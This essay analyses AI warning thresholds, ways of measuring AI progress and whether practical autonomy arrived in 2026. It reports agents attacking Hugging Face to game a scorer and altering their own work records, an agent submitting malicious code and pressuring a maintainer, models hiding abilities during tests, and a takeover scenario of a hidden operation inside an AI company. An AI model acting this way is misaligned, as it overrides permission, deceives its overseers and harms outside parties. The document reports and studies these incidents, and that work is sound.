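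Placing a threshold well therefore requires an estimate of the rate of progress. Even choosing a threshold low enough to be safe at any plausible rate requires estimating which rates are plausible. Etzioni's "ample time" also depended on such an estimate. Someone who rejects trend lines but trusts a threshold to give enough notice is still implicitly relying on a trend.

The rate may also change during the response. If the doubling time is seven months for the first nine months and three and a half months for the next nine, the threshold has to be about one-fourteenth of the dangerous level rather than one-sixth. Progress could accelerate like this if AI systems speed up AI research, and then even a forecaster who had measured the past rate perfectly would set the threshold too high.

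Governments and companies can improve safety more easily by shortening their response time than by lowering the threshold. They can draft the rules, build the off-switches and rehearse using them in advance. Cutting the response from 18 months to 6 reduces the necessary gap from 37 times to about 3 times, even at the faster pace. This is a good reason to do some of the work before anything alarming happens, and it applies equally to people who think that is a long way off.

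### Seeing the threshold late

The arithmetic so far applies only if somebody notices on the day a model crosses the threshold. They may notice later, because tests tend to understate what a model can do. A score records what a model achieved with particular instructions, software tools and a limited number of attempts. Another team may get much more from the same model a few months later with better tools or a larger budget. A failed test therefore shows that the testers didn't get the model to do something, which is weaker evidence than it looks that the model can't do it.

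A model could also hide an ability during tests, as one AI has already hidden bad behaviour. Gwern expects something similar with Sydney's personality, which may survive in later chatbots but be so hard to bring out that, when someone manages it, everyone will say that person's instructions created it.

If tests understate a model's time horizon by half, models will cross a threshold one doubling before the tests show it. The warning would then come seven months late at the slower pace of progress and three and a half months late at the faster. A suitable test may also not exist. METR's present tasks can reliably measure time horizons only up to 16 hours, so they couldn't reliably show that a model had crossed a 27-hour threshold.

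The other delay comes from secrecy. AI companies have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, and outsiders can test only the released ones. In Yudkowsky's squash court example, Fermi knew in the autumn of 1942 that the reactor was nearly ready, while a physicist outside the project might still have thought it impossible. If a company's best model is six months ahead of its public one, outsiders lose six months of warning whatever the doubling time is. To keep 18 months for a response, they would have to set their threshold 11 times below the dangerous level at the slower pace, or about 120 times below it at the faster.

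A developer that tests its own models during training doesn't have this delay, but everyone else then depends on the developer to report the results. A model can also do harm before its release if it escapes its sandbox, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

These losses add up. Suppose officials set a threshold at one-sixth of the dangerous level, expecting 18 months of warning at a seven-month doubling time. If their tests understate ability by half and they see only public models, which are six months behind, they get five months. If ability is also doubling every 105 days instead of every seven months, they see the threshold crossed about two and a half weeks after the dangerous model exists.

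## Has practical autonomy arrived, and did it settle the question?

People name practical autonomy more often than any other threshold, so it is a good test of whether anyone can tell when a threshold has been crossed. In 2026 AI agents did several things that sound like practical autonomy, but people still disagree about whether it has arrived. They disagree partly because the term covers several abilities, and a system can be very good at one and poor at another. An autonomous system has to finish long tasks alone, recover from its errors and judge open-ended work. To be dangerous by itself, it would probably also have to act without permission and gain resources such as money and computing power.

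### Long tasks with an answer key

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a software project of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Reading all the original code in that time would require reading about 100 lines a minute, eight hours a day, so the engineer can't have checked the work line by line. But automated tests can check a translation, because the new program should do whatever the old one did.

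It is harder to say whether a supervised agent is working alone. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google said that nobody had guided or corrected the final run, but it didn't say how many attempts came before it or whether anyone had restarted or repaired anything by hand. The critics still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

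Long tasks are difficult largely because mistakes pile up. Suppose a project has ten stages and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If it never notices its mistakes, it gets the whole project right only 35% of the time. If it catches and fixes half of them, that rises to 60%, and if it catches and fixes nine in ten, to 90%. An agent can therefore become much more useful just by getting better at noticing and fixing its mistakes.

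AI agents have quickly become better at working autonomously in computer security. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which a model must carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, recovering when a step fails. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On another Irregular test, neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

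The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). No model had beaten even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

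*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which is a fairly strong form of recovery from error. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulations.

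Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and all twelve runs were on one network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that the model's safeguards were off, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions made the attack easier, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had them too, they can't explain why it failed every time and its successors didn't.

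### Acting without permission

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test on tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to help the group learn something. Together they achieved things that the investigators thought even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

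OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in anyway. Some also altered parts of their own work records, on a small scale.

The investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, had only six days on site and looked mainly at one week of activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they reported that it removed nothing important beyond what they flagged.

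Later that month AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

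AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this wasn't an escape. In some runs a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But it sometimes misbehaved even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test to find out whether the model had thought it was all a game. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

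Estimates of how often agents do such things depend on where people look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of the company's models at work. The search found only four cases of Claude breaking into real systems, all of which the company already knew about. In each case, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

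The enormous number of records offers limited reassurance, because a first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them, and an agent without a connection can't attack anyone outside. Claude itself reviewed those 9.2 million. The rate of one in five comes from an extreme case, a hard hacking task with the safeguards off, so it would be a poor estimate for an agent booking someone's flights.

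There is less evidence about gaining resources. The agents in the July incidents acquired some, including shared tools and accounts that later agents could reuse, but they used them to pass a test rather than to operate independently. A convincing demonstration would be an agent that earned enough to pay for its own computing, or kept itself running where its developer couldn't switch it off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions that the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. That is a suitable task, but one attempt by one user wouldn't settle much. Better evidence would be valuable because the sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 exercise treated this kind of ability as a test of their disagreement.

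### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to automate its own staff's work. It gives models tasks its employees regularly do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results as it would a person's. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

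Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explained after an earlier round why 65% is still a failure. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work from a person, and the models may have earned their marks on the easier parts. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It didn't recognize this as its own error, so it couldn't correct it, and it presented the failures as a key finding about those models.

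In the November round, models also reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference seriously handicaps an agent working alone, because an agent that rates its poor work as good has no reason to try again.

Epoch's standard is demanding, however. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, and Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing the tasks that AI can do leaves the ones it fails, so "none on any task" makes AI look less capable than it is.

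Results on freelance work are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often agents complete real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects when the test was released, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. That is a sixfold improvement, but the agent still fell short of the professional standard on about five in six projects.

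*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concluded that early evidence suggested AI could not. However, OpenAI reported that its agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This gap would explain most of the results so far. If a computer can check an answer, developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts, and the finished agent can test its own work as it goes. A computer can check whether a break-in worked, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a research plan is worth carrying out.

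The evidence that a wide gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. Open-ended work has improved too, with the best score on Epoch's test rising from 65% in October to 82% in November. The two tests have no common scale, so it is hard to say whether that is faster or slower than going from no break-ins to twelve out of twelve.

The Hugging Face attack was technically impressive, but it rested on a wrong guess. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it, as people might have too. Hundreds of agents attacked a company mainly to learn how to get past a check that didn't exist.

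Practical autonomy has arrived for many long tasks in which an agent can tell whether it has succeeded, but not for most open-ended work. This is a mixed result for safety. Cyberattacks are among the tasks that agents can check for themselves, and, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, organisations' slow adoption of AI doesn't hold attackers back. To run a company, or to stay hidden for a year while people looked for it, an AI would need much more of the judgement that models still lack.

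### Who changed their mind?

If people had really been waiting for autonomy before worrying about AI, some of them should have become concerned in the summer of 2026. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". By the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI was monitoring its agents' full runs, including their written reasoning, and requiring models to pass an alignment check before its own staff could use them.

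California sued OpenAI on 16 November, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which implies that OpenAI had reason to act before it happened. A court can rule on that claim without deciding whether practical autonomy has arrived.

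President Trump's tone changed more visibly. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

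The "hoax" remark came two months after the break-in and nearly three weeks after the investigators published their findings, so the attack can't have persuaded him by itself, at least not quickly. He also changed his view more on whether AI is dangerous than on what the government should do about it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was worried before the attack and more worried afterward. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately to steal answers. In a post the same week as the report, she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. The operation might then recruit newer models and spread as the company, and later governments, came to depend on them.

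Several of those steps would require long-term planning and good judgement, which are weak points for current models. The July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had focused on fooling people, and that abilities are improving fast. She was therefore alarmed more by how much the agents had improved in half a year than by what they could do in July.

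In November, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that new evidence about the pace of progress at Anthropic was a "much bigger" update about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack. Cotra had been among the people most alarmed by the attack, the most dramatic display of AI autonomy so far, while Yann LeCun had been unmoved by it.

### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

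Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2024 that each alarming ability seems ordinary once it exists. His examples included an AI research system that tried to extend its own time limit, and an OpenAI model that accessed files it wasn't supposed to have during a hacking test. Either might have seemed frightening a few years earlier, but by the time they happened, people could explain them as a program solving its assigned problem in a way that somebody had failed to block.

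LeCun gave much the same explanation for the Hugging Face break-in, although it involved hundreds of agents and another company's computers. Yudkowsky expected no fire alarm for AI partly because such explanations are always available.

But some thresholds were poor signs of danger. Long division once took an educated person, and the calculators that learned to do it were harmless. Chess seemed to require general intelligence until a computer won without it. Oren Etzioni proposed conversation as an early warning sign, but chatbots can now converse well and most of their conversations have been harmless. People who dropped those thresholds had learned something about chess and conversation, and it would be unfair to accuse them of cheating.

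How much a threshold matters depends partly on why people chose it. Chess was a proxy for broader abilities, so it stopped being informative once a machine won without them. Attacking a company without permission is different because it is part of what people feared. The agents were only trying to pass a test, but they still carried out that kind of attack.

Meeting one condition doesn't mean the others have been met, though, and a sceptic can reasonably ask about them. If practical autonomy always meant long, open-ended projects in the real world, someone who says it has only partly arrived hasn't changed their standard. Someone who said in 2023 that AI would be worrying once it could act for hours without prompting has seen that happen, and should either worry or explain what was wrong with the threshold. Noah Smith did both after realising that he had overlooked code.

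People who are worried about AI can also shift their standards, by treating each new incident as proof and each quiet month as luck. Naming the next threshold in advance would hold both sides to it. The threshold might be an agent that pays its own computing bills for three months, or one that meets Epoch's employee standard on most tasks. They may not have long to name one, since another 17-point rise on the small, hand-graded test would take the best model to 99%, though one such rise isn't a trend.

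## How is the rate of AI progress measured?

To show a trend, researchers need many measurements on one scale, and an ordinary benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to provide them. Old models score near zero on a test that is hard for current ones, and a year or two later the best models score nearly 100%. Three scales cover longer periods: the time horizon, the capability index and pretraining loss. In 2026, progress appeared to be speeding up on some of these scales but not on others.

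### Timing people to grade machines

METR's scale is based on how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software and machine learning. Some took a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and the researchers averaged the times of the successful attempts at each task. For 21 tasks, they had to estimate the time.

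Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Models generally do worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.86, which makes its 80% horizon five times shorter, a typical gap in the 2025 study:

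| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 94% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 25 hours | 6% |

METR estimates *h* and *β* by finding the values that best fit the success rates. The chances are averages over many tasks, so they don't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every one-hour task. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

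The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a line. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in about 74 months, so these two models alone imply a doubling time of 6.3 months. The line through all the models gave a doubling time of 207 days, or just under seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

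Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend more than any one model's time horizon. If they had chosen unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon would be too short, but the slope would be about the same.

The slope still depends on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising one for a newer model makes the line steeper, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. For the same AI models, the estimated growth in horizons therefore went from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold.

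In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, so the 89-day figure isn't final either. That month, Ajeya Cotra used 118 days for the period since 2024. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the figure was about 3.6 months, or 110 days, by November. About 105 days is a fair summary for 2024 to 2026, though the last digit isn't reliable.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily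 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Any rapid growth through the 2-to-30-minute range was partly a result of using human time as the scale.

### Running out of long tasks

Highly capable models are difficult to measure with short tasks. Most tasks in METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report, and the longest took 30 hours. Once a model succeeds at most of them, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is near or beyond the longest in the data, so a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot.

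METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is just over a year of progress at a doubling time of 105 days. Cotra added that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applied to those tasks. By November, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Faisal reported that GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

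Some of the new tasks need a human judge. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results are informative but hard to put on a scale of hours. A task that every model fails can't show which model came closest.

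### One score from many tests

A capability index combines results from many sets of tasks, so it doesn't depend on any single one. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in spring 2026, when the index combined 37 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. This allows it to compare a 2023 model and a 2026 model that have no test in common, because models from the years between can connect them, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

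OpenAI's GPT-4o has an ECI score of 127 and its later model o3 has 149, but nobody can say what the extra 22 points allow a model to do. The index is more useful for comparing rates of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. METR's time horizon also began growing 40% faster in October 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. It seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

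That acceleration may have been a one-off for each company. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the scores by developer and found that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company took the lead after its own speed-up, which made it look as if the whole field had accelerated twice. If large-scale training in reasoning caused both jumps, Anthropic may just have adopted it later, and its recent pace is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

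An index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its Claude Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates on Epoch's version put the same model on trend. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, but a reader replied that the outside estimates only converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale. Either way, Anthropic's figure is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmarks its index includes.

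### How well a model guesses the next word

Pretraining loss is the oldest of the three measures and involves no tasks. Before developers train a model to answer questions or use tools, they train a base model to predict text. To measure its loss, they show it the beginning of a passage it hasn't seen and record the probability it gives to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a perfect predictor would score zero. If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 20%, the three values are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, and the loss is 0.84.

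In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's models predict text, data that companies normally keep secret (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki argued that most modern AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so the best way to follow progress is to track improvements in prediction.

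*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If a model typically gave the right token a 50% chance, a year of progress at the old rate would raise that to 51%, and a year at the new rate would raise it to 58%. Other ways of drawing the lines give ratios from four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

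A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the break simply shows OpenAI catching up after progressing more slowly than it should have. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Averaged over the whole period since late 2022, the fall in loss would be roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate rather than seven times. Anthropic's record fits this explanation fairly well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the break is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

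Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also mentions reasons to doubt the data: OpenAI used only a small sample of text, the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The token change could greatly affect the average loss. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 60, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 100. Their average losses are 0.50 and 0.60, a gap larger than four years of progress at the old rate. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the curve before 2026 could look too flat. The change wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the company changed its method again.

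More puzzlingly, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changes slope in early 2026. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. Pretraining loss measures something like a model's ability without that extra output, while benchmark scores also reflect how well the model uses it.

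Judged by loss alone, OpenAI would have seemed to make no progress while its models learned to reason. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss, so the 22 ECI points between them came from later training. Mowshowitz found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), considers loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in basing a safety limit on it, as Pachocki wants to do.

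I therefore treat the sevenfold figure as good evidence that OpenAI's base models are improving much faster than before, but as weak evidence that the same is true of AI in general. The index and the time horizon measure what finished models can do, and so far they show progress continuing at the fast pace of recent years.

### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these trends describe benchmarks and that real work looks completely different. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives agents' success rates on research tasks that OpenAI staff actually assigned to them. The agents' estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring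 training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

Naam turned such data into time horizons and compared them with those METR's trend implies. He used the 80% success rate because an assistant that fails half the time isn't very useful. METR hadn't measured all the models, so he estimated their METR horizons from their ECI scores. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The original version of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years, overshot the same two figures by 111 and 114 times.

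For the best AI available on 1 September, the same conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on the extrapolated trend, or about three days' work. The companies' own records imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolated figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

Naam attributes the gap between benchmark results and performance in everyday work to how researchers choose benchmark tasks. They use tasks that a computer can mark, which leaves out the vague instructions and half-finished code common in everyday work. He also says the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon, which grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

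Someone who trusts the trend can explain much of this gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and in one experiment Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. OpenAI presumably measures its tasks by how long they would take its own researchers, who know the code. Dividing Naam's factor of 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about 2 to 7 times, some of which must come from the messiness he describes. METR itself warns that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that horizons probably differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude.

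The ratio of 133 is less convincing than the ratio of 33. GPT-6 Astra, released later in September, had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would give GPT-6 Astra an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours rather than 26.7. The conversion from ECI scores probably produces a steeper trend than METR's measurements do.

Critics have also suggested to Naam that some of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible. I tested this with a rough curve through two points, 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at just under three hours. If one task in ten was impossible for reasons unrelated to the agent, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks rises from 12 minutes to about 26, which is still far too short to close the gap.

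In OpenAI's data, agents' success rate on tasks of the same length rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. This implies that their 50% time horizon grew between three and six times, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The doubling time would then be about three to four months, which matches METR's trend. The calculation assumes that the tasks stayed equally hard. Researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some progress, or learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it.

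Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. METR's own tasks show hints of this. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours for 50% success and 1 hour for 80%, a much wider gap than in 2025. The 80% figure matters more to an employer who can't check the work, but the 50% figure may matter more to a hacker who can see whether a break-in worked, since five independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real retries help less because a model fails some tasks every time.

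Naam is right that a time horizon shouldn't be read as a job description, and his comparison gives the best available idea of how large that mistake would be. His claim about the rate is weaker because it rests on four months of data at one success rate, and the success rates on longer tasks suggest the opposite.

### How far can the lines go?

Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the doubling times given above lead to very different places:

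| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025) | 140 hours | 460 hours |
| 118 days (Cotra, since 2024) | 340 hours | 2,900 hours |
| 89 days (METR in January, since 2024) | 690 hours | 11,800 hours |

A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the forecasts for two years ahead run from less than three months of work to almost six years. For planning, I wouldn't rely on forecasts more than about a year ahead, and even the one-year forecast is a range.

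The measures of AI progress will stop working before the forecast does. Timing one person on a one-year task would take nearly as many hours as all 800-odd attempts in METR's original study combined. By the time the person finished, several new generations of models would be out. Researchers can extend the ECI for as long as they write harder benchmarks, but a forecast of 180 points would still need translating into something people can picture. Loss has a floor, because no model can predict with certainty what a programmer will name a variable.

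Limited computing power could slow the trend. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, drove much of the recent growth. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, by raising the share to half. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute. Kwa and colleagues also listed compute as the most likely cause of a slowdown, although better algorithms might make up for part of the shortfall.

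Algorithmic progress also depends partly on compute. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his hypothetical example, the same method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, some algorithmic progress would stop too. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

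The time horizon doesn't show how much cost limits the use of AI, because a success counts however much it costs. The median OpenAI researcher now uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reach $23,000. A model that finishes a month-long project for more than a person would charge still raises the time horizon, but few companies would use it for that work.

The line could bend upwards if planning and recovering from errors are general skills, since a model able to manage a project of several weeks could then soon manage one of several months. Todd reports that many people expect this. A reader replied that junior programmers who can finish a feature in a few weeks still can't direct a project with a million lines of code. I think this is a good reply, because long projects need different judgement as well as more patience.

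The other measure is AI research acceleration. METR found evidence of it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the key material. Cotra estimated how much help researchers would need for AI progress to double in speed. Part of that progress comes from more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and people, so if the two matter equally, the people would have to become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the help would have to keep growing to maintain the new speed. Cotra guesses that doubling the speed today would take enough help to make researchers about ten times as productive.

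Earlier in the year, Todd thought a realistic figure was 1.6 times, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. A doubling time of 105 days would then shrink to 88, which is too close to METR's January estimate for anyone to notice the change in the time horizons. If progress doubled in speed, the doubling time would be about 52 days, and time horizons would grow about 130-fold in a year instead of elevenfold, which would soon be noticeable despite METR's wide intervals.

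## Have forecasters really underestimated AI progress?

People who worry about the rate of progress often add that AI keeps beating forecasts, and George Rosenfeld gave this as one of his reasons for alarm. AI has beaten most forecasts about benchmarks and mathematics since 2021. But people have also predicted for decades machines that didn't arrive, and driverless cars have missed most of the dates their makers gave.

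The record below includes both sorts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025.

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | Missed | Too fast |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | AI substantially solved within a generation | Missed | Too fast |
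| Elon Musk, 2015 | Fully autonomous Teslas by 2017 | Missed | Too fast |
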